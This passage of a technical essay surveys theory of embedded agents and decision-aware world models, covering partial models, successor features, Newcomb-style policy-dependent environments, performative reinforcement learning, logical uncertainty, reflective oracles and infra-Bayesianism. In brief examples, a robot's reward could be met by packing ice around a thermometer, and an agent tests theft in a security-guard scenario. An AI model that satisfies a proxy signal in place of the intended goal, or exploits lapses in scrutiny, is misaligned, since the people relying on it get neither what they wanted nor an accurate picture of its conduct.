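*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) begins with agents that cannot learn their whole environment. It considers deterministic policies that use only the current state and the goal. For any $\delta$ below 1, a policy of this kind that is not optimal fails to meet the required standard on some goal, possibly a very deep one. This is plausible because small shortfalls compound over repeated steps. An agent that does 99% as well as possible on each of 100 independent steps does only 37% as well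 as possible on the whole sequence, and less than 1% as well over 500 steps.

They then consider agents that are competent at only a few goals. An agent that does well on bets about a single transition must have an accurate model of that transition, but it may be wrong about everything else. In a maze with 625 squares, they used such bets to find which transitions an agent modeled accurately. When they put a key and a door at transitions that passed the test, the agent found nearly optimal routes to them. When they put a pen and paper at transitions that failed, the agent behaved erratically and often got stuck in loops.

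This suits a small agent, which can use its limited capacity for the transitions its tasks depend on. However, the test compares the agent's bets with the true transition probabilities, which the researchers took from their simulator. An embedded agent would need a reliable outside estimate of these probabilities to find out which parts of its model it could trust.

### A limited family of goals

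A defender of decision-aware models can reply that real agents do not face every possible goal. A warehouse robot, for example, will not be rewarded for predicting how often the third lamp flickers. As long as every reward depends only on the aisle and the robot's action, the four-number model remains correct for policies that ignore the lamps, however often the reward changes. Nayebi argues more generally that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions that none of its goals depend on.

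Successor features are a way to exploit a limited family of goals. They apply when every reward in the family is a weighted sum of $d$ fixed features of the state:

$$r(s) = w_1\phi_1(s) + \dots + w_d\phi_d(s)$$

For each policy, the agent learns the successor features $\psi_i(s)$, which are the expected discounted totals of each feature. The policy's value under any reward in the family is $w_1\psi_1(s) + \dots + w_d\psi_d(s)$, so when the goal changes, the agent changes only the weights $w_i$.

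Suppose the features are parcels delivered and battery power used. From the robot's current state, a fast policy has totals of 8 parcels and 5 units of power, and a slow policy has totals of 5 parcels and 1 unit. If the reward is 1 per parcel with a penalty of 0.5 per unit of power, the fast policy has a value of 5.5 and the slow one 4.5. If the penalty rises to 1, the values become 3 and 4, and the robot can switch to the slow policy without learning anything new.

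The same reasoning applies to decision-aware models. Each successor feature is the value function for a reward equal to that feature. If a model gives correct values for the $d$ features under a given set of policies, it also gives correct values under those policies for every reward that is a weighted sum of those features. If $d$ is 10 and the environment has 2,048 states, this requires far less of the model than handling every reward. As $d$ approaches the number of states, the model again has to describe the whole environment.

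The saving covers only the policies the agent has stored. If power costs 6 per unit, both policies have negative values and the robot should stay parked, but it will not discover this from its successor features unless parking is one of its stored policies. The new goal must also be a weighted sum of the old features. Letcher and colleagues point out that this excludes many simple goals. For example, representing rewards for reaching each possible region of a continuous space would require infinitely many features. In their test with the simulated arm, successor features based on position could not have produced the correct values for goals about speed.

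*What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* (Vakalis, 2026) reports an experiment showing that a model's contents can closely follow its training goals. Four hidden quantities affected a video that also contained a much more noticeable distraction. A model trained to predict a single value captured about 10% of the variation in the four quantities, compared with about 77% for a model trained to predict all four. As the number of independent predictions rose from one to four, so did the number of quantities the model retained. When the quantities were easy to see in every frame, however, training the model to reconstruct the video was enough to capture them. Adding some ordinary prediction to a decision-aware model can therefore prepare it for goals its designers did not foresee, but the extra detail takes up some of the model's capacity.

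### Goals about things in the world

An embedded agent whose goals are about things in the world also needs a model that represents those things. Suppose designers want a robot to keep a crate of vaccine cold, and they reward it according to a thermometer in the crate. A model can give correct values for this reward without representing the vaccine. Cooling the crate and packing ice around the thermometer have the same value in the model if they produce the same readings. If the designers later decide that only the vaccine's temperature should count, they cannot express the new goal in this model, because nothing in it represents the vaccine.

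The type of goal also matters when Cifuentes extends the theorem about general agents to agents that cannot see the full state. The extension works if the goals concern the environment's real states, even ones the agent cannot recognize. If the goals concern only observations, an optimal agent may not need to know the true transition probabilities. In the extreme case where every state looks the same, those probabilities don't affect which policy is best. Goals about observations can therefore be easier to model, but achieving them may not achieve what people wanted.

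Even when an agent's model includes the right things, the agent may later replace it with a better one that describes the world differently. Demski and Garrabrant call the resulting problem an ontological crisis. A model's ontology is the set of things and properties it uses to describe the world. In an ontological crisis, an agent realizes that its model, or even its goal, uses a different ontology from the real world's.

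For example, suppose an explorer with a flat map wants to travel as far east as possible. The map has an eastern edge, so the goal specifies a destination. The explorer then learns that the world is round, which means no place is furthest east. The explorer could head for the place at the edge of the old map, keep traveling east forever, or give up the goal. The new map is more accurate, but it does not determine which option the explorer should choose.

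Demski and Garrabrant list ontological crises among the open problems for agents that are smaller than their world. A decision-aware model can avoid the problem while the goal is just to earn a reward signal, because the old and new models both have to predict the same signal. But if someone has written the goal in terms of the model's internal states, retraining can change what those states represent. Predicting every pixel of the robot's camera feed does not remove the difficulty either, because someone still has to specify which pixel patterns count as the vaccine.

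## Can the model capture a world that responds to the agent's own policy?

If other drivers know that a self-driving car always gives way, they may cut in front of it more often. The car's results then depend on its policy as well as on what it does at any one junction. An environment is policy-dependent if it reacts to the agent's policy itself, and not only to the agent's actions. A decision-aware model can still assign every policy its true value in some of these environments, but in others no model of the usual kind can.

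### One response for each action

Grimm and colleagues define the environment as a Markov decision process, so its response depends only on the current state and the agent's action, not on the policy that produced the action. For example, it responds the same way to a car braking whether the car's policy always brakes in that state or does so by chance.

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) shows how this assumption can make a sensible experiment misleading. Suppose a car chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which it has chosen, so they treat it the same way every day. The experiment will probably favor careful driving, which prevents accidents and makes trips only a little longer. But if a company then deploys many cars that always drive carefully, other drivers learn this and start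 cutting in. Trips take much longer, and some of the safety benefit disappears.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) also mentions predictors, markets and institutions, which can all form expectations about an agent and respond to them. For example, if traders know that a fund buys a certain share every Friday afternoon, they can buy it that morning and sell it to the fund at a higher price. The fund pays more because traders know its rule, even if its purchases are no larger than anyone else's.

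A more detailed state can sometimes solve the problem. Drivers who learn by watching respond to the car's past actions. If the model's state included the car's reputation, the model could predict how each action would change it, and the environment would be a Markov decision process again. This doesn't work for a predictor that reads the agent's program before the agent has done anything, because there are no past actions to put in the state.

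### Maps that change the road

Demski and Garrabrant describe an extreme case, a mapmaker whose map a construction crew sets out to disprove. They compare it to the liar paradox ("This sentence is not true"). The map is part of the world it describes, so a different map would make a different world, and the crew makes sure that no map is accurate.

They avoid this problem by randomizing. Suppose the road can pass north or south of a hill, and the map gives the northern route a probability $q$. If the crew builds the northern route with probability $1-q$, a forecast of 90% is wrong because the true probability is 10%, but a forecast of 50% is right. At least one correct forecast exists whenever the true probability changes continuously with the forecast.

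*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of predictions that influence what they predict, notes that most such situations allow a perfectly accurate probability forecast, but that this forecast can score arbitrarily badly. The 50% map, for instance, doesn't help anyone who wants to know where the road will go.

An agent's policy can have the same effect as the map. Once others can read the policy, they can respond to it, so each policy the agent might choose leads to a different world. The agent needs to know how good each policy would be in the world it leads to.

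### Newcomb's problem

The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent sees an opaque box and a transparent box containing $1,000. It may take either the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing, and nothing if it expected two-boxing.

Philosophers disagree about the right choice, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets out both sides. Two-boxing brings $1,000 more whatever the predictor did, but one-boxers end up richer. Some philosophers reply that the problem rewards irrationality. One compromise is that a rational person would prepare by becoming disposed to one-box, even if two-boxing is the rational act once the boxes are filled. The designer of a learning agent is also preparing, because the predictor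 will read the policy before filling the box.

Aryal and colleagues use smaller payoffs:

| | Predictor expects one-boxing | Predictor expects two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent one-boxes | 10 | 0 |
| Agent two-boxes | 11 | 1 |

Let $p$ be the probability that the agent's policy one-boxes, and let $a$ be the predictor's accuracy, from 0.5 to 1. The predictor reads the policy and expects one-boxing with probability

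$$q = (2a-1)\,p + (1-a)$$

A perfect predictor expects one-boxing with probability $p$, while a predictor with an accuracy of 0.5 ignores the policy and guesses. If the agent always one-boxes, $q$ equals $a$ and the agent earns $10a$ on average. If it always two-boxes, it earns $11(1-a) + a$, or $11 - 10a$. One-boxing is therefore better when $a$ is above 0.55. (Aryal and colleagues report that their infra-Bayesian agent chose the best policy consistently.)

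Neither Aryal and colleagues nor Bell and colleagues apply value equivalence to problems like this, so the calculations that follow are not theirs. The opaque box contains 10 with probability $q$ whatever the agent does, and two-boxing adds 1. The policy's value for one round is therefore

$$10q + (1-p) = (11-10a) + (20a-11)\,p$$

This is a straight line in $p$. A model with one state and two fixed rewards, $10a$ for one-boxing and $11-10a$ for two-boxing, gives the policy a value of $10a\,p + (11-10a)(1-p)$, which is the same line. The model is therefore proper value equivalent (PVE) for every policy, including randomized ones, and planning with it finds the best policy.

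The model does this without representing the predictor, and its rewards for individual actions are usually wrong. At $a = 0.9$, it assigns 9 to one-boxing and 2 to two-boxing, but an agent that chooses each half the time averages 5 when it one-boxes and 6 when it two-boxes. Both pairs average 5.5, so the model still gets the agent's overall average reward right. Bell and colleagues point out that if a predictor forecasts the agent's action with a fixed accuracy, and the agent cannot randomize unpredictably, the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process. Its rewards would be the same two as in this model.

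### Why a learner may still choose badly

Most learners would not find this model, because they compare actions instead of policies. With $a = 0.9$, they would see these averages:

| Current policy | Average when one-boxing | Average when two-boxing | Value of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-box | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| One-box half the time | 5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Always two-box | 1 | 2 | 2 |

If the policy never takes an action, the averages for that action come from rare experiments. Two-boxing averages 1 more than one-boxing in every row, so a learner that acts on this comparison moves towards two-boxing and ends up with 2 instead of 9.

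Training the model to predict every observation would not help. If the agent one-boxes half the time, a perfectly accurate model will predict that the opaque box is full half the time. A planner that treats that probability as fixed will two-box. MuZero's loss compares each predicted reward with the reward that followed a particular action, so with data from that policy, its model would also predict a higher reward for two-boxing.

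The agent can find the better model by fitting it to the values of whole policies. Suppose it always one-boxes for a while and averages 9, then one-boxes half the time and averages 5.5. The only fixed rewards that match both results are 9 for one-boxing and 2 for two-boxing. This requires the agent to follow each policy long enough to measure its value, and the predictor to respond to each policy.

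Occasional experiments do not show how the world would respond if the agent changed its policy. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent that applies for a job as a security guard, where the interviewer can read its source code. The interviewer may overlook a small chance of a random theft, so stealing can look profitable when the agent tries it as an experiment. But if the agent stole as a matter of policy, the interviewer would see that it was untrustworthy.

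### Policies that a learner can settle on

Bell and colleagues prove general results about agents that estimate the value of each action in each state and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes is the best one available, given that the agent follows that policy. The term comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who proposed that rational decisions should meet a similar condition.

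"Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments" shows that if an agent keeps trying every action, its estimates become accurate, and its policy converges, then the policy it converges to must be ratifiable. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is always to two-box, so such an agent cannot converge to one-boxing, the best policy. An agent that stops experimenting could settle on one-boxing, but only because it no longer checks what two-boxing would earn.

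A learner that never settles may do better. Suppose, again with $a = 0.9$, that an agent judges each action by its average reward over the agent's whole history. While the agent mostly one-boxes, it averages 9, and its rare tests of two-boxing average 10. These tests eventually raise its two-boxing average above 9, so it switches. The predictor then expects two-boxing, the agent earns only about 2 per round, and its two-boxing average soon drops below 9 again. Each round after a switch offsets the effect of about seven tests on that average, so the agent one-boxes nearly all the time. But an agent that starts by two-boxing earns 2 and averages only 1 when it tests one-boxing, so it keeps two-boxing. The conditions Bell and colleagues prove for long-run behavior allow both outcomes.

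Keeping the model up to date helps when a planner overrates a policy, but it does not solve this problem either. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) studies an agent that repeatedly finds a policy for its current environment, deploys it, and lets the environment change in response. The paper calls a policy stable if it is optimal in the environment it creates, and shows that a stable policy may not be the best overall.

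In their example, an agent takes action $a$ with probability $\theta$ and action $b$ otherwise. The reward is $0.5 - \epsilon\theta$ for $a$ and $0.5 + \epsilon\theta$ for $b$. Always choosing $b$ is stable and earns 0.5. But if $\epsilon$ is 0.2, choosing $a$ 25% of the time earns 0.525, because doing so raises the reward for $b$. Mandal and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable policy if the environment responds gradually enough and the agent's objective includes a strong enough penalty on extreme solutions. In Newcomb's problem, retraining without that penalty leads directly to two-boxing.

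### Death in Damascus

The one-state model itself fails on another puzzle, Death in Damascus. A man can spend the night in Damascus or Aleppo, and Death has predicted which city he will choose and will wait for him there. Whichever city he chooses, his choice suggests that he would have been safer in the other.

Suppose that survival is worth 1 and death 0, that the man's policy chooses Damascus with probability $p$, and that Death draws a guess from the same policy. The man survives if he chooses Damascus and Death guesses Aleppo, or the reverse. The policy's value is

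$$p(1-p) + (1-p)\,p = 2p(1-p)$$

Always choosing Damascus and always choosing Aleppo both earn 0, while an even mix earns 0.5, the highest possible value. A one-state model with fixed rewards for the two cities predicts values that form a straight line in $p$, but the true values form a curve. A line can meet this curve at no more than two points, so no such model predicts the correct value for more than two policies.

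If the model is right about both deterministic policies, it gives each city a reward of 0, and so gives every mixture of the two policies a value of 0. Planning with this model gives the man no reason to prefer the even mix to certain death, so the guarantee that a model need only be PVE for deterministic policies fails.

An approximate model does not help much. The line with the smallest maximum error is flat at 0.25, and it is wrong by 0.25 at both ends and in the middle. If the model has an error of at most $e$ for every policy in a set, the agent can lose up to $2e$ compared with the best policy in that set. Here that is 0.5, the most the agent could have earned.

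Refitting the model makes the man switch between cities. Suppose he chooses Damascus 60% of the time. Death waits in Aleppo 40% of the time, so the refitted model gives Aleppo a reward of 0.6 and Damascus 0.4. He plans with this model and always goes to Aleppo, where Death is now certain to be waiting. After the next refit he always goes to Damascus, and Death is waiting there too. He earns 0 every time, although each model exactly describes the environment that produced its data.

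Here the right policy, the even mix, is also the only ratifiable one. But an agent that usually takes the action with the highest estimated value, and occasionally explores, cannot settle on it because it never mixes evenly. Bell and colleagues had more success with agents that gave similar probabilities to actions with similar estimates. In a version where the best policy is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, these agents reliably found it if they reduced their randomness slowly enough. The researchers also constructed a three-action problem in which agents of this kind never settle on a policy, even though a ratifiable one exists.

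The agent's randomness must also come after the prediction. If the man tosses a coin each morning to choose a city, he earns 0.5 if Death reads his policy before the toss and 0 if Death reads it after. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) studies agents that draw a new policy for each episode, in environments that respond to the policy drawn. Such an agent can always find a mixture of policies that is stable in the sense that no small change to the policies looks better on average. But if state transitions depend on the policy, then in some environments a larger change looks better whatever mixture the agent uses.

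### Adding the prediction to the model

A model with more states can reproduce the curve. Suppose the policy picks Death's predicted city in the first state and the man's destination in the second. The model stores the first choice and gives a reward of 1 if the two cities differ. If the policy chooses Damascus with probability $p$ both times, its value is $2p(1-p)$, as in the real problem (ignoring any discount for the extra step).

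But an ordinary planner chooses the best action separately in each state, so it would pick Damascus for the prediction and Aleppo for the journey, and calculate that survival is certain. The real agent has only one policy for both choices, so the planner would have to treat the two states as indistinguishable. This resembles a problem of imperfect memory, in which an agent cannot tell which of several similar decisions it is facing. Bell and colleagues note that such problems are closely related to Newcomb's problem.

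The model also has to describe how the predictor works, which here means including the agent's own policy. In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) consider environments that can simulate the agent and respond to what it would do. They argue that an agent needs to reflect on itself to do well across many such environments.

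### Treating whole policies as actions

The agent can avoid modeling the predictor by treating each policy as a single action. In Death in Damascus, for example, it could choose among eleven policies, with $p$ equal to 0, 0.1, …, 1. Each policy has a fixed average reward, so the problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process with eleven actions. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents that learned the values of policies converged to the best policy they considered.

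However, the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. If the agent has ten states and can choose any of eleven probabilities in each, it has $11^{10}$ policies, or about 26 billion. Without further assumptions, testing one policy provides no information about the others, so the model is just a list of policy values.

An agent that knows something about the predictor may need to test fewer policies. If the man knows that Death draws one guess from his policy, then he knows the value is a quadratic function of $p$, and testing three policies is enough to find the whole curve. Bell and colleagues also suggest training a network to predict a policy's value from a description of the policy, though they leave open how practical this would be.

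Poker programs face the same problem, because an opponent can exploit a player who bluffs too often. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with a version of rock-paper-scissors that doubles the stakes whenever either player chooses scissors. The best policy is to choose rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%. Against an opponent who plays this way, all three moves have an expected value of zero, so a search that looks only at these values, as AlphaZero's would, cannot find the right probabilities.

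The program ReBeL solves this by searching over whole policies. In a simple card game with 52 possible private cards and three moves, a single "action" in this search consists of 156 probabilities, one for each combination of card and move. There are far too many such actions to try them all, but in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the search can improve the probabilities gradually. ReBeL beat a top professional at two-player Texas hold'em, but its guarantee covers only such zero-sum games. A self-driving car may not be able to use this method, because other drivers are not trying to make it lose.

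A more general approach is to change the policy slightly, let the environment respond, and measure whether the policy's value improves. In Newcomb's problem with $a = 0.9$, raising the probability of one-boxing from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the average reward from 5.5 to 6.2, even though two-boxing still looks better by 1 when the agent compares actions. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) uses such measurements in the first method proven to find a nearly optimal policy in polynomial time.

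However, small steps can lead to the wrong policy. Bell and colleagues describe a game in which the agent plays with a partner who uses the same policy. Each gets 2 if both choose $a$, 1 if both choose $b$, and nothing if their choices differ. If the agent starts by choosing $a$ 20% of the time, it averages 0.72. Raising this to 30% lowers the average to 0.67, while reducing it to 10% raises the average to 0.83. If the agent keeps making small changes that raise its average, it ends up always choosing $b$ and earning 1, when it could have earned 2 by always choosing $a$.

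Chen and Huang rule out such traps by requiring the environment to respond smoothly and the agent to visit every state often enough. They also add a bonus for randomness, which must be large enough to outweigh the environment's response. The policy they find is optimal for the reward plus the bonus, so in an environment that responds strongly, it may be far more random than the policy that earns the most reward.

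## Can the model account for the agent's own computation?

A decision-aware model can reflect some of the agent's own limits, because an agent that learns values from its own results also learns how well it tends to plan. But the theory behind these models assumes that planning takes no time or computation, and it does not account for changes to the agent's memory, code or way of learning.

### Knowing the rules but not what follows from them

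Anyone who knows the rules of chess has an exact model of the game, but nobody knows whether White can force a win. This is an example of logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from things one already believes.

Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner has no computation to do. Demski and Garrabrant compare it to a scale with possible worlds as weights, where each observation removes the worlds it contradicts. But if an agent needs a year to work out whether a hypothesis predicts rain tomorrow, the agent can't use tomorrow's weather as evidence for or against that hypothesis in time to be useful.

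One natural remedy is to give mathematical statements probabilities and update them whenever the agent proves something. However, it follows from Gödel's first incompleteness theorem that no computable set of probabilities can respect every consequence of a sufficiently rich theory. The agent therefore starts without a single correct hypothesis, and its beliefs can swing back and forth as it proves more, much like those of the agent watching coin flips. Non-realizability returns here even for an agent that knows the true laws of physics. Logical induction, which Garrabrant and others proposed in 2016, relaxes the standard, so that the agent's beliefs only have to withstand bets about facts that can be computed quickly. (Infra-Bayesian physicalism, an extension of infra-Bayesianism, includes facts about computations in its hypotheses.)

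### The cost of planning

The guarantee for proper value equivalence (PVE) applies to a policy that is optimal in the model, but doesn't help the agent find that policy. The rules of chess give every policy its true value, so the guarantee applies to them, but a player who knows only the rules still has to find a good move. The bounds for approximate models also apply to a policy that is optimal in the model.

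In chess, each step is easy to compute, and the difficulty comes from the number of possible games. In the guessing game with the trillion-step program, by contrast, the agent could not compute even the next reward.

Planning also takes place in the world. In a Markov decision process, the state stays fixed until the agent acts, but a real warehouse keeps changing while a robot plans. Suppose the robot's plan is worth 70 after one second of search, each doubling of the search time adds 5, and each second of delay subtracts 1.

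| Search time | Value of the plan | Cost of delay | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 70 | 1 | 69 |
| 2 seconds | 75 | 2 | 73 |
| 4 seconds | 80 | 4 | 76 |
| 8 seconds | 85 | 8 | 77 |
| 16 seconds | 90 | 16 | 74 |

The robot should search for eight seconds, but a model that gives each plan its correct value and leaves out the delay makes the sixteen-second plan look best.

A designer could include the delay in the model by treating "search for another second" as an action and the contents of the robot's memory as part of the state. But planning with this larger model also takes time, and the robot has to predict what a search will find before running it. A robot that tried to choose its thinking time perfectly would first have to decide how long to think about that choice. In practice, the designer sets a limit on search, as in MuZero, or the robot learns roughly how much search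 is worthwhile.

### Values that forecast the agent's own planning

Learned values let an agent plan with less computation, because they store the results of computation it has already done. A chess player who remembers that a certain endgame is usually lost doesn't need to analyze it again.

MuZero's values also contain information about MuZero itself, because their training targets come from games it played using search and, in Atari, partly from the search's estimates. The values therefore predict how well MuZero will do if it keeps planning in its usual way, not how well a perfect planner would do.

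For example, suppose MuZero is playing White in a position where White can force a win, but its search often misses the winning moves, so it wins only 60% of the time. MuZero learns a win probability of about 60%, which is more useful to it than a perfect planner's 100% when it decides whether to enter the position. It treats a settled mathematical fact as uncertain, as an agent with limited resources should, without having a model of its own search. This interpretation follows from how MuZero trains, but Schrittwieser and colleagues do not discuss logical uncertainty.

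The forecasts are reliable only if future planning resembles past planning. When the researchers gave MuZero much longer to search in Go than it had in training, its stored values were those of a weaker player. Cutting the search time instead would have made the values too optimistic. Meulemans and colleagues propose agents that plan a few steps ahead, much as MuZero does, but estimate values from predictions about the future instead of past data. Such an agent can take into account that it will have learned more by then.

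A decision-aware model can learn about the agent's hardware indirectly. If a robot often drives past a furnace that overheats its processor, and plans badly as a result, its value estimates for states near the furnace will fall. The model doesn't have to represent the processor, as long as the robot can observe its own location.

This works only for changes that happen often enough to learn from. A robot that considers rewriting its learning rule or erasing half its memory has no record of how such changes turn out, and it may be unable to undo them. A policy's value also becomes an unreliable guide, because a robot with a damaged processor may be unable to follow the policy. Meulemans and colleagues leave open how an embedded agent could safely change its own algorithm or goals.

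### When the model's gap shrinks but the real one doesn't

Many planners estimate an action's value by simulating random futures, called rollouts, in the model. They need more rollouts to tell two actions apart when the actions have similar values. If each rollout earns 0 or 1 with about equal probability, a planner needs roughly 200 rollouts of each action to distinguish two whose averages differ by 0.1, and about 20,000 of each if they differ by 0.01. The number grows without limit as the difference approaches zero.

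Usually the planner can stop early, because choosing the worse of two nearly equal actions does little harm. Lumbreras, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *An Irreducible Quantum Advantage in Aligning World Models with Reality*, show that this reasoning can fail because the gap between two actions may shrink in the model while staying large in the world. Citing earlier work, they point out that the planner may then need arbitrarily many rollouts to identify the model's best action with fixed confidence.

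The example is a clock that ticks for a random number of steps, then breaks and resets. At each step the agent can wait, take a fixed penalty to reset the clock, or bet that it will tick once more. Betting also resets the clock. The probability of another tick rises and falls with the clock's age in a pattern that never exactly repeats, so the better choice keeps switching between resetting and betting.

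As long as the clock keeps ticking, the predictions of any model with a finite classical memory eventually approach a repeating cycle. Lumbreras and colleagues prove that every such model fails in at least one of two ways. Either the gap it predicts between the best two actions becomes arbitrarily small at ages where the real gap stays above a fixed amount, or it chooses a wrong action at least half the time in the long run. When they fitted models with 5, 50 and 500 memory states, the larger ones stayed accurate for longer, but all three eventually chose wrongly about half the time. A quantum memory with a single three-level system avoids both failures.

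More rollouts would not fix this, because they show only which action has the highest value under the model. However, the failures occur in situations that a good agent would avoid. With the settings used for the fitted models, fewer than one clock in 70 million would reach 20 ticks, even if the agent always waited. Waiting is never the best action in the main example, so an optimal agent would reset the clock immediately or bet, and would never encounter an old clock. The result is therefore more serious for models that must give correct values after every possible history than for models that only need to guide a good agent from the start.

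### Agents that reason about their own code

Including the agent's program in the model can create a new problem, as Demski and Garrabrant show with the "five-and-ten problem." An agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It knows its own code and searches for proofs about what each choice would earn. It takes the $5 if it proves that doing so earns more, and otherwise takes the $10.

The agent would take the $5 if it proved the statement "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing." The first part would then be true, and so would the second, because in logic an if-then statement with a false premise is true. The agent can therefore prove that a proof of the statement would make the statement true. Löb's theorem then implies that the statement has a proof. Given enough time, the agent finds it and takes the $5, so extra thinking causes the mistake.

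An ordinary decision-aware model avoids this trap because it treats the action as an input and doesn't have to deduce which action the agent will take. Leaving the agent out of the model can therefore be an advantage, but it is harder when other agents predict this one, for instance by reading its policy. If two equally powerful agents each try to run the other's program, neither simulation ever finishes.

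Reflective oracles remove this obstacle in theory. They are idealized devices that answer questions about programs that can consult them, such as whether a program outputs 1 with a probability above some number.

Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always gave the same answer, that answer would be wrong. The oracle instead answers yes half the time, so the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, the borderline at which a random answer is allowed. Two players can likewise query the oracle about each other's moves without simulating each other endlessly.

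No computer can fully implement a reflective oracle. Demski and Garrabrant point out that agents based on these oracles need unlimited processing power and know every consequence of their beliefs. The oracles let equally powerful agents model one another consistently, but they do not address logical uncertainty.

Meulemans and colleagues add an oracle that answers questions about a single predictor. The predictor averages over programs that can consult the oracle, giving simpler programs more weight. Their agents use the oracle to predict their own actions as well as their observations. Each agent is uncertain which policy it is running, so it can treat several actions as possible. Meulemans and colleagues offer this as an alternative to asking what would happen if a known program did something it does not do.

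The agent can then infer something about other agents from its own choice. Suppose two copies of an agent play a game in which each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other gets nothing. An agent that treats its copy's move as fixed will defect, because defecting earns more whichever move the copy makes. An agent that expects its copy to make the same choice compares 3 with 1 and cooperates. Whether cooperating is rational here is disputed for much the same reasons as one-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

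The new oracle requires all agents to share the same prior, and it supports planning only a limited number of steps ahead. Self-prediction can also make dogmatic beliefs worse. An agent may treat a departure from its usual policy as evidence that it lives in a world with little reward, and so never depart from that policy.

The ideal agents in this theory are uncomputable, and Meulemans and colleagues expect practical versions to lack a grain of truth. They also note that explicit reasoning can help an imperfect predictor by giving it more computation, but an ideal predictor wouldn't need it. The theory describes what an agent would believe after it had finished thinking, but a real agent has to act before then.

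### An agent inside a larger computation

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* starts with a finite agent instead. It treats the world as a computation that can run any program, and the agent as a small part of that computation. One such world is Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next color depends on its own color and those of its eight neighbors. A suitable pattern of cells can work as a computer, so the grid could in principle run an agent.

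If everything that affects the agent's internal state passes through its inputs, the agent is provably equivalent to a policy with memory acting in a partially observable Markov decision process, a decision process whose state the agent cannot fully see. The world has infinitely many possible states and the agent's memory is finite, so there are always some patterns of behavior it cannot produce.

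The equivalence is good news for decision-aware models because it means the usual framework can describe an agent made of the same material as its world. But the equivalence counts every outside influence as an input, including a picture from a robot's camera and a hacker's edit to its memory. The rule for how the robot's memory changes must then cover the effects of hacking as well as learning, so the designer no longer controls the whole rule.

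The paper also proposes a measure of an agent's ability to keep adapting, called interactivity:

$$K(\text{future}) - K(\text{future} \mid \text{past})$$

Here $K(\text{future})$ is the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's future inputs and actions, and the second term is that length when the program can use the past. Both terms are small if the agent repeats one action in an unchanging world, and both are large and nearly equal if its behavior is random. Interactivity is high when behavior is complex but the past makes it predictable. The researchers prove that the highest interactivity an agent can reach depends on its capacity.

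Interactivity is generally uncomputable, so the researchers approximate it by comparing the errors of a predictor that keeps learning with those of a frozen copy. If the predictor stops learning, the two make the same errors and their estimate of interactivity is zero. Their conclusion that an agent must never stop learning therefore follows largely from how they measure interactivity.

In their experiments, the agent observed only its own actions, so it had nothing to model except itself. Agents whose policies were deep networks with ReLU, a common nonlinear component, failed to sustain their scores, and their actions had no predictable pattern. Agents with deep linear networks sustained their scores by producing waves of actions that changed over time. Adding layers raised these agents' scores considerably, while widening the layers helped only slightly. The researchers speculate that an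 agent that can sustain a given level of interactivity could also learn any reward-seeking behavior that requires no more than that level, but these experiments included no external reward.

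## How does infra-Bayesianism handle a world outside the hypothesis set?

Infra-Bayesianism lets an agent use hypotheses that describe only part of its world. Such a hypothesis can be true even if the agent cannot represent the whole world, and the agent can learn and rely on it without assuming anything about the rest. Kosoy developed the theory with Alexander Appel, building on work by economists and decision theorists on imprecise probability.

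Kosoy gave an example in an interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan. The world is an endless sequence of bits, and the agent's hypothesis covers only every second bit. The other bits may follow any pattern, even one that no computer could produce. A Bayesian hypothesis cannot leave those bits open, because it has to give every possible sequence a probability.

In a second interview, Filan's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy adds that a Bayesian's mistakes about the odd bits can ruin what it learns about the even ones. Suppose the even bits are 0 in 90% of cases and the odd bits are always 1. The agent considers two hypotheses: every bit is 0 with probability 0.9, or every bit is a fair coin flip. The first is right about the even bits, and each even bit favors it by a factor of about 1.4 on average. But each odd bit favors the second by a factor of 5, so the agent becomes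 almost certain that all the bits are coin flips and loses a correct belief about the even bits. If both hypotheses had left the odd bits open, the agent would have chosen between them using only the even bits.

### Knightian uncertainty and credal sets

Knightian uncertainty is uncertainty to which the agent assigns no probabilities. It is named after the economist Frank Knight, who wrote about "unmeasurable uncertainty" in 1921. The standard example, from Daniel Ellsberg in 1961, is an urn of 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. A Bayesian chooses a probability for drawing red, perhaps 0.5. An infra-Bayesian can instead keep the whole range of probabilities from 0 to 1, and narrow it to 0 to 0.25 after learning that at most 25 balls are red.

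Each of these ranges is a credal set, which is a closed convex set of probability distributions. "Closed" means that the set includes its boundary, and "convex" means that it includes every mixture of its members. The probabilities from 0 to 0.25 together with those from 0.75 to 1 do not form a credal set, because 0.5, an equal mixture of 0.25 and 0.75, is missing. An agent that thinks both 0.25 and 0.75 are possible should also allow for 0.5, because someone might toss a coin to choose between two such urns.

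The expected value of a quantity $f$ under a credal set $\Psi$ is the lowest expected value that any member gives it:

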